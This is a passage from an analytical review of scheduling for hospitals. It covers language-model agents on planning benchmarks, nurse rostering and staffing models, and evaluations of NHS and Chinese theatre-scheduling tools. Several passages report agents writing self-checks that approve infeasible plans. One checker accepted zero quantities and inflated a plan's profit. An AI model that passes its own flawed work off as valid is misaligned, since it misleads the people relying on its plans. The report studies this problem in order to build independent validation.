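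The cost changed much less than the score. GPT-5.3-Codex's cost and score imply a lower bound of about 109,860, only about 2,100 below the reference. Using that bound, the scores of 0.843 and 0.357 correspond to costs of about 110,520 and 112,570, a difference of less than 2%. The plan was still feasible. An agent can guard against this kind of error by calculating the full cost of every finished plan and keeping the plan with the lowest cost.

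With the guides, eight of the 107 tasks went from fail to pass and twelve went from pass to fail. If the guides made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time. Feasibility on hard tasks rose from 24% to 35%, and the guides may have helped, but this result also comes from one run with the guides and one without.

### Results by difficulty

Li and colleagues rated each task's difficulty in advance, considering how strongly its rules interact as well as its size. They tested 14 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. These are five of them, as published in June 2026:

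| Model | Feasible: easy | Feasible: medium | Feasible: hard | Passed: easy | Passed: medium | Passed: hard | Passed: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 68% | 32% | 47% | 39% | 21% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 59% | 21% | 50% | 39% | 15% | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 50% | 68% | 32% | 31% | 44% | 21% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 46% | 23% | 40% | 28% | 14% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50% | 20% | 6% | 41% | 2% | 3% | 14% |

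A plan can meet most of its requirements and still be infeasible. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on 467 planning problems that they had to answer in text. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 met 92% of the individual requirements, but only 63% of its plans met all of them. Small chances of breaking each requirement add up over a plan, just as small chances of each operation overrunning add up over a day.

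Li and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by the first stage that went wrong, and traced 54.8% to the modelling stage. In some of these attempts, the agent missed a rule or encoded one wrongly. The group apparently also includes attempts where the model was too large or fragile to produce a plan, so the share due to rules alone may be lower. More computing time would not correct a missing rule. Most of the other failed attempts either produced a feasible but poor plan or ran out of time.

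### Why hundreds of self-checks can miss an error

Claude Opus 4.6's checks missed the double-booked scope because they examined one block at a time, as its scheduling model did. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the surgery task as its example of a "correlated specification error", in which a program and its checks share an omission or a misreading. The checks then compare the plan with the agent's understanding of the rules, which may differ from the actual rules.

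In the clearest case that Li and colleagues report, a food production plan passed 516 of the agent's own checks but was infeasible because it exceeded Tuesday's limit on chicken production. The plan also scored higher than the researchers had shown any valid plan could, which would have been a warning to anyone who knew that upper bound. In a railway task, an agent's checker approved a timetable in which all 14 trains broke the rules on station stops.

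An infeasible plan can also look better than a correct one. In one easy task, agents planned production for a 3D-printing workshop where every order had a minimum quantity. GPT-5.4 wrote a program that could decline orders and a checker that accepted a quantity of zero. The resulting plan left out three orders and showed a profit of 12,306, compared with 11,688 for another agent's correct plan. A solver will break any rule left out of its program if that improves the result, so a hospital that compares plans by cost before checking them will tend to favour plans that break rules. For example, an agent that treated urgent patients' due dates as optional might produce lists with less overtime.

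Who writes the checks matters much more than how many there are. Suppose an agent misreads an important rule in 10% of tasks. If somebody else writes the checks and independently misreads that rule 10% of the time, the error gets past both in 1% of tasks. If the agent writes both the plan and the checks from the same reading, the error gets through in 10% of tasks, whether there are five checks or 516. In practice, the agent and the other author may misread the same ambiguous sentence, so a separate author helps less than this example suggests. An agent's own checks are still useful for finding programming slips, such as a patient missing from the output.

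Ma and colleagues tested how much separate checking helps. Their system runs programs that recalculate many of the constraints from the task's published rules, and it starts another agent in a fresh session to look for rules that the plan breaks. In October 2026 they reported that GPT-5.4 passed 43% of the tasks with this system, compared with the 36% that Li and colleagues had published. The feasibility rate rose from 57% to 67%.

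Some of this improvement may not carry over to new tasks, because Ma and colleagues used results from the same 107 tasks to develop the system. They also tested the system with parts removed on six hard tasks. The full system had passed five of the six, and without the fresh-session agent it passed none. This comparison probably exaggerates the agent's contribution, because the full system had done unusually well on those six tasks. It passed only 12 of the 34 hard tasks overall, and would probably have passed fewer than five of the six if rerun with nothing removed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in a fresh session can also share the biases of the model that wrote the plan.

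### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Li and colleagues measured this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on every task:

| Difficulty | Average pass rate | Passed at least once | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32 tasks) | 39.6% | 56.3% | 21.9% |
| Medium (41 tasks) | 28.5% | 43.9% | 14.6% |
| Hard (34 tasks) | 13.7% | 32.4% | 2.9% |

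Across all tasks, the agent passed 47 at least once in three attempts (pass@3) but only 14 all three times (pass^3). *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, reports both measures because the gap between them shows how consistent a model is.

If every attempt at every task had the same probability *p* of success, the agent would pass a share 1 − (1 − *p*)³ of tasks at least once in three attempts and *p*³ every time. For the hard tasks, these formulas give 36% and 0.3%, close to the real results, so success on a hard task was largely due to chance. For the easy tasks, they give 78% and 6%. The real results there were more consistent than equal probabilities would produce, because the agent could solve some easy tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

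A hospital could run an agent three times and use the best plan, but only if it can tell which plans are feasible. The agent's own checks may approve all three. Without a separate validator, the hospital would in effect be choosing at random, with the average success rate shown in the first column.

### What newer models change

The evidence on newer models comes mostly from other tasks. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave four models exact mathematical descriptions of problems in stock control, queues and product selection. In all ten problem classes, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, was on average better than or within 0.1% of the best method in earlier papers. Results improved sharply across models released less than eight months apart, so better models may soon remove much of the poor optimisation that Li and colleagues found. Baek deliberately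 did not test whether a model can turn a hospital's written rules into the right mathematical problem.

Wang and colleagues did test that step, in a study published in October 2026. Their 31 tasks come from paid planning projects in ten industries, and a hidden validator checked the plans. They ran each model five times on every task. With the Claude Code harness, the feasibility rate was 88% for Grok 4.6, 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 77% for Claude Opus 5. These rates are not directly comparable with the June results because the tasks differ, and they too predate some current models. Feasible plans were on average about as good as the experts' plans. Infeasible plans accounted for about 86% of the gap between the experts and Grok 4.6, the best model in the main comparison.

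The harness also had a large effect on the feasibility rate. With OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose to 93%, while GLM-5.3-Flash's fell from 63% to 37%. A hospital therefore has to test the whole system it plans to use, not just the model.

The published variation between runs implies that Claude Opus 5 failed five or six of the 31 tasks in all five runs and had mixed results on only three. Running it again would not have helped with those five or six. There was at most one task that Grok 4.6 failed in every run, so a hospital with a good validator could have found a feasible plan for nearly every task by rerunning the model.

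In health care more broadly, *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tested agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 75 tasks. It found that agents improved steadily from one generation to the next but were still far from solving all the tasks.

### What needs a separate check at any skill level

Newer models will probably misread fewer rules that the brief states clearly, but when a rule is ambiguous or missing, even a more capable model may have to guess what the hospital wants. Wang and colleagues let agents question a simulated client at any time, but the agents asked 87% to 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. Later questions were rare, but with one model, 71% of those asked while it was still correcting a complete plan helped to resolve a specific problem. A hospital could require an agent to list its assumptions about shared staff and equipment at that stage, and have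 a theatre manager confirm them.

A hospital also needs a validator when the feasibility rate is high. If 93% of an agent's weekly surgery plans were feasible, about four plans a year would be infeasible, and the agent might report all of them as valid. The hospital could not measure the 93% rate without a check from outside the agent.

To keep the validator separate, people who know the theatres should write its rules without first looking at the agent's code. They can then test it on deliberately broken plans, such as one that books the only robotic scope in two theatres at the same time. A validator can also be too strict. Li and colleagues used agents to help build their validators, and human reviewers then checked them, but any remaining mistake could have caused the test to count a good plan as infeasible. A hospital can look for such mistakes by running its validator on past lists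 that staff carried out without problems. If the validator rejects many of them, one of its rules is probably wrong.

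## Rostering and calling in nurses

Several of the theatre models described so far, including those of Lex and colleagues and of Dolatkhah and colleagues, put no limit on the number of nurses available. In practice, the roster sets that limit weeks earlier by giving each nurse a pattern of shifts. If the roster fails, an operating list that was feasible in the model has no nurses to staff it.

### What a roster must satisfy

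The basic requirement is cover, the number of nurses each shift needs. Some nurses on a shift must have particular skills, such as being able to take charge of a ward. Rest rules set a minimum gap between shifts, normally 11 hours in the EU, and contracts limit each nurse's hours. In some places the law also sets a nurse-to-patient ratio. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on a general medical or surgical ward, so cover there must rise with the number of patients. Requests for days off are usually soft constraints.

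A single absence can make a roster infeasible. Suppose that, over three days, a ward needs two nurses on each day shift (7:00 to 19:00) and one on each night shift (19:00 to 7:00), with a senior nurse on every shift. Nurses must have 11 hours' rest between shifts and can work at most two shifts in the three days.

| Nurse | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (senior) | Night | Night | Off |
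| B (senior) | Day | Off | Day |
| C (senior) | Off | Day | Night |
| D | Day | Day | Off |
| E | Off | Off | Day |

This roster obeys every rule. If D is ill on Tuesday, E can take the shift, but nobody can replace C on Wednesday because A has already worked two shifts, B is on duty until 19:00, and neither D nor E is senior. Knowing on Monday that C would be absent would not have helped, because the ward needs a senior nurse on six shifts and its senior nurses can now cover only five. Counting total shifts would not reveal this shortage, since the five nurses could still work nine between them, exactly as many as the ward needs. The ward must either ask A to work beyond the contract limit or bring in a senior nurse from elsewhere.

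### Language models that write rosters

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested 13 language models on 1,132 scheduling problems written in words, including 149 nurse rosters. The rosters come from two established collections. The 69 INRC problems, from an international competition, have 10 to 50 nurses and cover 28 days. The 80 NSPLib problems have 25 nurses and cover one week.

The models had no tools, so they had to write the complete roster as text without calling a solver or producing code. A program then checked the roster against the hard constraints. The agents in ORAgentBench had an easier task in this respect because they could write and run programs.

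| Collection and difficulty | Problems | Feasible: average of 13 models | Feasible: GPT-5.4 | Feasible: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRC, easy | 33 | 97.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| INRC, medium | 18 | 62.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| INRC, hard | 18 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| NSPLib, easy | 27 | 27.9% | 0% | 100% |
| NSPLib, medium | 27 | 31.1% | 0% | 85.2% |
| NSPLib, hard | 26 | 28.7% | 0% | 88.5% |

On the hardest INRC problems, 234 attempts produced four feasible rosters. Three came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-5.4 mini, both among the smaller models tested. These problems are complicated and also long, since a roster for 50 nurses over 28 days involves 1,400 decisions about who works when, compared with 175 in NSPLib.

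However, some failures may come from the test rather than the models. On the medium INRC problems, nine of the 13 models solved exactly 12 out of 18, and none solved more. Since both strong and weak models stopped at 12, the obstacle may be the remaining problems themselves, or how they are worded or checked.

In NSPLib, the choice of model mattered far more than the difficulty label. Six models produced no feasible roster at any difficulty level. The labels rank problems by the penalty of their best known roster, so a "hard" problem is one where even that roster breaks many preferences. The rules of a hard problem are not necessarily harder to satisfy.

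Feasible rosters could also be very poor. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced 44 feasible plans in the whole benchmark, 41 of them INRC rosters. The median penalty for the 44 plans was more than six times that of the best known solution. A ward using such a roster would have enough nurses on each shift, but many would be working patterns that the roster was supposed to avoid.

### The same rules in a different order

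Sharma and Sharma also presented the same problems with only the order of the rules changed. A reliable scheduler should break the same number of rules in either order. For the typical model, the median change in broken rules per assignment was 0.045, or four to five broken rules in a roster with 100 shifts. Some plans improved and others got worse. The change was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.116, while GPT-5.5's median change was zero.

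For five models, the change was clearly larger than the difference between one random reordering and another. This comparison is cautious, because the difference between two reorderings is also an effect of order. However, the figures combine all types of scheduling problem in the benchmark, and only about a third of the 470 problems in this test were rosters.

A separate comparison, which changed the names, wording and order of rules together, gives results for rosters alone. GPT-5.5's feasibility rate on NSPLib fell from 100% to 91.2%, while the average for all models on INRC hardly changed, from 63.4% to 63.1%. A hospital that tests a language model should therefore try several versions of its own rules, including one in which a manager has added a new rule at the end.

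The models produced fewer feasible rosters when they wrote solver code than when they wrote the rosters directly. Sharma and Sharma tested this with nine of the models, not including GPT-5.5. On average, the share of feasible rosters fell from 63% to 24% on INRC and from 20% to 3% on NSPLib. Writing code helped with factory schedules, where GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100%. This is probably because factory problems repeat a few simple rules many times, whereas a roster has many different kinds of rule and the code must include all of them.

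These results came out in August 2026, but the newest model tested dates from April. GPT-5.5 appeared only seven weeks after GPT-5.4, which had solved no NSPLib problems. Part of GPT-5.5's improvement may reflect different default settings, because the researchers did not turn on extended reasoning. Current models, several releases newer, would probably do much better, although no later results on these two collections appear to have been published. In a follow-up, *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma had smaller models describe each problem in a simple formal language and left the planning to a solver. This raised the best model's feasibility rate from 23.7% to 55.3%. But the test scored plans by how soon all the work was finished, which is a goal for factories and projects, not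 rosters.

### Choosing base staff and extra staff

A roster also depends on a forecast of how many nurses each shift will need. This is especially difficult for emergency departments, which draw up rosters weeks before they know how many patients will come. *Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing* (Hu, Chan and Dong, 2025) treats staffing as a decision in two stages. The hospital books base staff weeks ahead, then calls in extra nurses at higher pay when it has a better forecast. It cannot send base staff home if the earlier forecast was too high.

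Let N₁ be the number of base nurses, each costing c₁ per hour, and N₂ the number of extra nurses, each costing c₂. Patients arrive at a rate Λ, which the hospital learns only at the second stage. Each patient in the queue costs *h* per hour, each one who leaves without being seen costs *a*, and γ is the rate at which waiting patients give up. If Q is the average number of patients waiting, the hospital should choose N₁ to minimise

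c₁N₁ + E[min over N₂ of {c₂N₂ + (*h* + *a*γ) × Q(N₁ + N₂, Λ)}].

The second minimum is inside the average because the hospital chooses N₂ separately for each shift, after learning Λ.

An approximate solution follows from the same kind of reasoning as the best length to book for an operation. One more base nurse costs c₁ on every shift. On shifts that would otherwise need an extra nurse, the hospital saves c₂. It should therefore add base nurses until

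P(nurses needed > N₁) = c₁/c₂.

If extra nurses cost one and a half times as much as base nurses, the hospital should book so few base nurses that it has to call in extra ones for two shifts out of three. Hu, Chan and Dong then add a margin for chance variation, proportional to the square root of the workload. In one of their examples, with enough work for 100 nurses on average, the hospital books 94 base nurses and calls in about 19 more. If it could not call anyone in, it would book 150. The two-stage plan cost about 18% less than booking everyone in advance, including the cost of waiting.

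The second stage is most valuable when the arrival rate varies a lot from one shift to the next. Even at a constant rate, the number of patients varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. In the New York emergency department that Hu, Chan and Dong studied, a typical Monday day shift had 207 patients. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 14 for that shift, and changes in the arrival rate alone give about 21. A better forecast can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from changes in the rate.

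In a detailed simulation of that department, the rule cut annual staffing costs by 10% to 16%, or $2 million to $3 million, and kept the average wait below 30 minutes. The 16% saving is relative to an older one-stage rule.

### How much the second stage adds

That older rule is a weak basis for comparison. *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (Yang and Shen, 2026) took the New York arrival figures and searched for better plans by simulating each one. Base nurses earned $45 an hour and extra nurses $67.50. The weekly costs included charges for waiting and for patients who left.

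| Staffing rule | Cost per week | Base shifts | Extra shifts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older one-stage rule | $1,087,000 | 1,534 | 0 | 75 minutes |
| One stage, tuned by simulation | $875,000 | 1,522 | 0 | 13 minutes |
| Hu, Chan and Dong's two-stage rule | $944,000 | 1,381 | 224 | 4 minutes |
| Two stages, tuned by simulation | $870,000 | 1,454 | 34 | 15 minutes |

The two one-stage plans use almost the same number of nurses, but the tuned plan costs a fifth less because it spreads them better across the week. Adding a second stage to the tuned plan saves only another 0.6%. For this hospital, most of the benefit comes from a better base roster, which requires no calls to nurses at short notice. The second stage saved more in some of Yang and Shen's other tests, where demand varied more and the cost of waiting was higher.

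The tuned two-stage plan is 8% cheaper than Hu, Chan and Dong's, but patients wait about ten minutes longer. Which plan is better depends on the dollar value placed on waiting, here $67.50 per patient per hour. At the wages given, Hu, Chan and Dong's plan costs about $115,000 a week more in pay, which a hospital might reasonably spend if long waits there are dangerous.

### When the forecast is wrong

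Both two-stage plans in the table assume that the hospital knows the arrival rate exactly before each shift. Hu, Chan and Dong also examined the case where it does not. They split the variation in the arrival rate into a part the second forecast predicts and a part it misses, and kept the total the same.

The cost of the best rule, which allows for forecast errors, rose from 131 to 157 as the standard deviation of the part the forecast missed rose from 10% to 70% of the total. It still beat the one-stage rules at every level tested. A version that treated the forecast as exact did worse than the older one-stage rule once the missed part reached 50% of the total standard deviation, which is only a quarter of the variance.

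Real forecasts may well miss more than that. In the earlier forecasting study behind this work, adding information such as the weather and current crowding reduced the typical error from 16.4 to 15.3 patients, which cut the squared error by about 13%. Some of the remaining error is chance variation that no forecast could remove, and the staffing rule already allows for it. But the improvement is small enough that a hospital should use the version of the rule that also allows for forecast errors.

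### A pilot with real nurses

*Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the method in an adult emergency department with about 90,000 visits a year. The researchers recorded 57 days of normal practice in May and June 2022, then used the software for 69 days until early September. Each morning the software forecast the next day's arrivals and emailed the nursing managers a recommended number of nurses. The managers could choose a different number, and reported their reasons when they did.

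After adjustment for factors such as arrivals and waiting times, staffing cost $162 an hour less during the pilot, which would be $1.4 million over a year. The average wait rose from 29 to 33 minutes. The pilot had no comparison department, so some of the difference may be due to other changes over the summer, such as the fall in the number of nurses employed there from 60 to 53.

The saving is also hard to credit to the software's recommendations, because the hospital often could not follow them. On day shifts, managers reported following the recommendation 17.4% of the time and being unable to find enough nurses 40.6% of the time. The department averaged 18.6 nurses on duty during the pilot, compared with 21.1 before, and the $162 saving is roughly what those 2.5 nurses would have cost at $65 an hour. But the department was also 3.5 nurses short of the recommended number, which must therefore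 have averaged about 22. Following the software completely would have meant slightly more nurses than before, and probably little or no saving.

Hu and colleagues estimate that each missing nurse added two minutes to patients' average wait, and that staffing more than 20% below the recommendation added another 2.3 minutes. The basic model assumes that extra nurses are always available. To make this more realistic, Hu, Chan and Dong suggest paying some nurses a small fee to be on call. A hospital that cannot do this should schedule more base staff than the formula recommends.

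### The dispute over computed staffing levels

The pilot's software forecast the number of patients. Other systems also estimate how much care each patient needs and calculate staffing from that. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026), for example, adds up the predicted risks of intensive-care patients and turns the total into a staffing target. In a simulated surge where extra nurses took two hours to arrive, its method left a shortage of 24 nurse-hours over a day, compared with 35 under a rule that called for nurses only after a shortage had appeared. The demand was synthetic, so the test does not show whether predicted risk is a good measure of nursing work.

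National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed nurses in early 2024. Many of those whose hospitals used software to score patients from their medical records said that the scores did not match their own assessments. The union argues that such scores leave out work that the record does not show, such as calming a frightened patient or teaching a family how to provide care at home. The survey is reasonable evidence that nurses and software disagree, but much weaker evidence of harm, because it asked for nurses' accounts and did not compare patients' outcomes with and without the software. Nurses who dislike a system may also be more willing to answer a union's questions about it.

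Developers reply that forecasts match staff to patients better than fixed habits do. Columbia Business School's *AI driven nurse staffing can cut costs and maintain patient access* makes this case for the emergency department pilot, citing less reliance on travel nurses and on extra staff called in at short notice. The pilot's measure of the mismatch between workload and staffing fell by 34%. But that measure used a ratio of one nurse to four patients, and counted a patient waiting for a bed elsewhere in the hospital as a third of a patient. It gave the same weight to someone with a sprained ankle as to someone who was confused and agitated, so the fall does not address the unions' objection, which is about differences between patients.

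The two sides agree on some risks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that frequent calls at short notice could stress nurses, that the same nurses might be called repeatedly, and that poorly prepared nurses could make more errors. Software that assigns work to individual nurses may also come under the employment provisions of AI law.

A trial could settle much of the dispute by comparing staffing shortfalls and patient outcomes on similar wards with and without the software, preferably with the wards chosen at random. Researchers should not measure the shortfall against the software's own target, because lowering the target would reduce the shortfall without adding nurses. They could instead use the legal ratio, or have the nurse in charge estimate how many staff the shift needs before seeing the software's figure. Outcomes should include falls, medication errors and deaths as well as waiting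 times.

Such a trial would have to be large. In the pilot, only about 0.1% of patients left without being seen, roughly 14 people before the software and 19 with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial change in either direction. A trial would need about 78,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.15%. Each group would equal ten months of visits to the pilot department, and would have to be larger if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

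## Scheduling systems in daily hospital use: before-and-after evidence

Hospitals that use scheduling software every day usually judge it by comparing results before and after adoption, as the nurse-staffing pilot did. One such system is in use at a large hospital in China, and another at dozens of hospitals in England. Both follow written rules, and neither appears to learn from past data. They therefore provide evidence about how staff use a scheduler and how hospitals measure its effects, whereas Duke's deployment tested a learned model.

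### One-click assignment in Yinchuan

The Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System runs at the General Hospital of Ningxia Medical University in Yinchuan, which uses about 52 theatres and does more than 200 operations a day. Until July 2025, staff assigned every room and nurse by hand, which took about seven hours a day.

Surgeons still submit their requests by 10:30 each morning. A scheduler clicks one button to assign rooms and another to assign nurses. The software searches a weekly table for a room that belongs to the surgeon, then to the leader of the surgeon's team, and finally to the department.

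Most of the 130 theatre nurses belong to one of 12 specialty groups, such as orthopaedics, and the less experienced ones form a general pool. The software leaves out anyone the head nurse has marked as absent and picks a nurse from the group that matches the operation. It uses another group only when nobody in the right one is available, and records this as a mismatch. It marks high-risk patients, such as those aged 70 or over, with a colour that prompts schedulers to choose an experienced nurse. The anaesthetists' rota is outside the system, so a plan can give every operation a suitable nurse and still lack an anaesthetist.

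Schedulers can change any assignment. *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* compares the first half of 2025 with the second:

| | January–June, by hand | July–December, with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling time per day | 7.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Operations with a nurse from the matching group | 78.6% | 94.3% |
| Nurses satisfied that performance pay was fair | 61.5% | 88.3% |

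Schedulers spend about 30 minutes of the remaining two hours checking the software's assignments, 60 minutes adjusting complex cases and 30 minutes fitting in emergencies, which the software cannot do. The study does not report how many assignments they changed or why.

The fall in scheduling time is convincing even without a control group, because the software does the matching that used to fill the day, and few other changes could save five hours. Schedulers who start at 10:30 can finish at about 12:30 instead of 17:30, which leaves an afternoon to spot problems. The paper is inconsistent about who measured the time. According to its methods section, an independent research assistant did so using the system's logs, but according to its limitations section, the schedulers recorded the times themselves. Self-recording could exaggerate the saving, but probably not by several hours.

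The number of operations without a matching nurse fell from about 45 a day to 12. This result is less informative, because the software picks nurses by the same rule that the researchers used to score it. A match means only that the nurse belongs to the right group, so a matched nurse may lack experience of that operation. Matching also makes up 30% of each nurse's performance score, which gives staff a reason to avoid recorded mismatches.

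The researchers included the month in a regression to try to rule out seasonal effects. However, the regression cannot separate the effect of the season from the effect of the software, because staff scheduled by hand from January to June and used the software from July to December.

Some of the printed statistics are also wrong. The test statistic for scheduling time should be about 52, not 8.32, and the one for matching should be about 4,185, not 418.6. The correct values are stronger evidence of a difference, so the errors do not overturn the results, but they are a reason to be cautious about figures that readers cannot check.

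Cancellations and overtime are among those figures. The paper describes both as "similar" in the two periods, without giving numbers, but later lists them among the outcomes the researchers did not measure. If they were similar, the software saved the schedulers time without making the day of surgery run better or worse. The study contains no evidence on how long emergency patients waited.

### The English tool: shared data and written rules

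The NHS Federated Data Platform connects data that English hospitals hold in separate systems. In 2023, a group led by the American software company Palantir won the £330 million contract to supply it. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) describes the platform as an overlay that provides a single view of a hospital's datasets without copying them all into one central database.

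Its theatre tool, the Inpatients Care Co-ordination Solution, mostly displays shared data about patients and theatre sessions in one place, so that schedulers can find free time and suitable patients to fill it. According to NHS England's *Inpatients CCS*, which mentions no trained model, the tool also suggests plans for theatre sessions up to 12 weeks ahead, using a "rule-based view".

That may change. Digital Health News' *NHS to expand AI use through federated data platform* (2026) describes a leaked March 2026 memo with plans for AI products on the platform, including one for theatre scheduling. Results from the present tool would be weak evidence about such a product, because the tool only displays existing data. Its display can be wrong or out of date, but a learned scheduler can also underestimate how long an operation will take or produce an infeasible plan.

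### An interrupted time series at two London hospitals

The main study of the tool covers Chelsea and Westminster Hospital and West Middlesex University Hospital, which adopted it in January 2022. The study appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in a journal in March 2026. It uses an interrupted time series, a method that fits a line to the weeks before a change and measures how far later weeks depart from it. The standard regression is

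Yₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂Aₜ + β₃Aₜ(*t* − *t*₀) + εₜ.

Here Yₜ is the outcome in week *t*, such as the share of theatre time in use, and *t*₀ is the first week with the tool. Aₜ is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. β₀ and β₁ describe the old level and trend. β₂ is the level term, the sudden jump when the tool arrives, and β₃ is the slope term, the change in the weekly trend. εₜ is the variation the lines do not explain. Extending the old line, β₀ + β₁*t*, past *t*₀ gives the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the tool.

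Digital Health News' *FDP digital scheduling tool improves theatre utilisation, finds study* reports that booked theatre use was 15% above the counterfactual and actual use was 12.2% above it. Bookings per session rose from 3.5 to 3.8 in six months. The baseline was the 45 weeks ending in December 2021.

The results for cancellations are harder to interpret. After the tool arrived, the cancellation rate rose by 2.1% per week, but the researchers call the absolute change negligible because the median rate was 5.2% both before and after. A stable median does not rule out a rising trend. If the rate grew by 2.1% of its own value every week for 26 weeks, it could have climbed from 4.0% to 6.8% with a median of about 5.2%. Weekly figures would be more useful than the two medians.

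Staff could also keep using the old scheduling system throughout the study. Kanthan Theivendran, an orthopaedic surgeon quoted by Digital Health News, pointed out that the study has no data on how many people logged in to the new tool or how long they used it. Without such data, nobody can tell whether theatre use rose most in the departments that used the tool most.

### How four bad weeks can look like a successful tool

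The baseline ended during the omicron wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had severe staff sickness and were cancelling planned operations. An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a hospital uses 75% of its theatre time for the first 41 weeks of a 45-week baseline, then 60% for the last four because of a wave of infections. It then adopts a tool that has no effect, and theatre use returns to 75% for the next 26 weeks.

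Because of the four bad weeks, the fitted line falls by 0.16 percentage points a week. It averages 67.9% when extended over the following 26 weeks. The regression's estimated effect is therefore an immediate jump of 5.1 points and an improving trend, which together average 7.1 points.

| Method | Estimated effect of a useless tool |
|---|---|
| Average after adoption minus average before | +1.3 points (2%) |
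| Interrupted time series, all 45 baseline weeks | +7.1 points (10%) |
| Interrupted time series, without the last four baseline weeks | 0 |
| Interrupted time series, minus the result for a similar hospital without the tool | 0 |

The more sophisticated method does worse than the simple comparison of averages because it treats the bad weeks as the start of a decline that would have continued. Its advantage is that it accounts for a steady trend that began before the tool arrived, which a comparison of averages would attribute to the tool. It does not correct for a separate event around the time of adoption.

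In April 2026, a *BMJ* article by Rhiannon Mihranian Osborne argued that something like this had happened in London. Digital Health News' *Chelsea and Westminster FDP success ‘flawed’, finds analysis* (2026) reports that the article drew on internal NHS data, in which the trust (the NHS organisation that runs both hospitals) and others in the region followed almost identical paths from late 2020 through 2022. The data showed "no meaningful difference" between trusts that had adopted the tool and those that had not. Louis Mosley, head of Palantir's British business, replied that the article was "engineered to mislead" because the baseline was a 45-week trend and the omicron problem was flagged in the study itself.

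The example's baseline is also 45 weeks long, so length alone is not a good defence. But the bias at the London hospitals could go in either direction. Their baseline began in about February 2021, soon after an earlier wave, and recovery that spring would have tilted the line upwards and made the tool look less effective. The similar paths of other trusts are therefore a stronger objection than the omicron weeks alone. A published analysis with those trusts as a control group could settle the question better than arguing about the baseline.

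### The count of additional patients

The official claims rest on a simpler calculation. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) reports 111,589 additional patients treated in theatres by the end of March 2026, when 39 trusts were benefiting from the theatre module. NHS England's *Methods for the published uptake and benefits information* gives the formula for each trust:

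additional patients = cases since adoption − (average weekly cases before adoption × weeks since adoption).

The total covers planned operations across all the trusts and leaves out injuries. It includes any increase, whether it comes from the tool, a new theatre, extra weekend lists or recovery from the pandemic.

The total can also keep growing long after a hospital has stopped improving. Suppose a trust did 180 operations a week before it adopted the tool and has done 200 a week ever since, for reasons unrelated to the tool. The trust would add 20 patients to the total every week, or 3,120 over three years, which is more than the official average of 2,861 per trust.

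On 6 June 2026, NHS England added a statement to its methods page that it could not draw causal conclusions from these comparisons. Three days later, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, a minister credited the platform with helping more than 100,000 additional patients to have procedures, "partly by increasing theatre utilisation".

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026) reviewed complaints about these figures. NHS England told the regulator that its earlier description had not claimed to demonstrate causality either. It agreed to put the warning on the main results page, plan the release of figures for each trust and consider comparisons with a control group. Squirrell (2026) explains an objection from Foxglove, a campaign group that opposes Palantir's role in the NHS, that the total concealed each trust's contribution.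 The objection is reasonable whatever one thinks of Palantir, because a gain at nearly every trust would be better evidence than a large gain at a few.

For the platform's discharge-planning tool, NHS England reports a 13.58% fall in delays among patients who had been in hospital for at least a week. But the Health Foundation, an independent charity, found no evidence of measurable improvement in discharge performance at the trusts using the tool, according to a letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026). The theatre tool may do better under independent analysis, but its official figure has the same weakness.

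### Hospitals' own figures

NHS England also publishes hospitals' own accounts, which it does not verify. In one, *Chesterfield Royal Hospital drives theatre efficiency with help from new digital tool*, the hospital reports treating 232 more patients between April and December 2024 than in the same period of 2023, a rise of 3.7%, and scheduling 5% more theatre sessions. If the two figures cover the same lists, patients per session fell by about 1%, although a hospital executive credits the gain to "getting more cases done per list". The extra sessions may be a benefit of the tool, but they also need staff, who may have come from elsewhere.

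Chesterfield's figures for ear, nose and throat surgery are more relevant to safety. Before the launch, 78% of those lists overran, by an average of 56 minutes, and the hospital reports that overruns have fallen considerably since. The hospital ran the launch as a wider improvement project, so other changes in staff habits may explain part of the fall.

Coventry and Warwickshire's hospital trust began using its scheduling system in March 2025. NHS England's *More patients going through surgery in Coventry and Warwickshire* reports 25% more scheduled cases and an 8.7% improvement in booked theatre use, among other figures. Both of these figures describe planned operations, some of which may be cancelled, so a hospital also needs to report how many took place.

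The choice of dates alone can make a system appear to have an effect. *From Paper to Platform*, a study of electronic booking at a large hospital, reports that surgical volume rose by 31%. This figure compares April 2025, when staff still booked on paper and the hospital did 990 operations, with July, when it did 1,297 using the electronic system. In June, also with the electronic system, it did 981, slightly fewer than in April.

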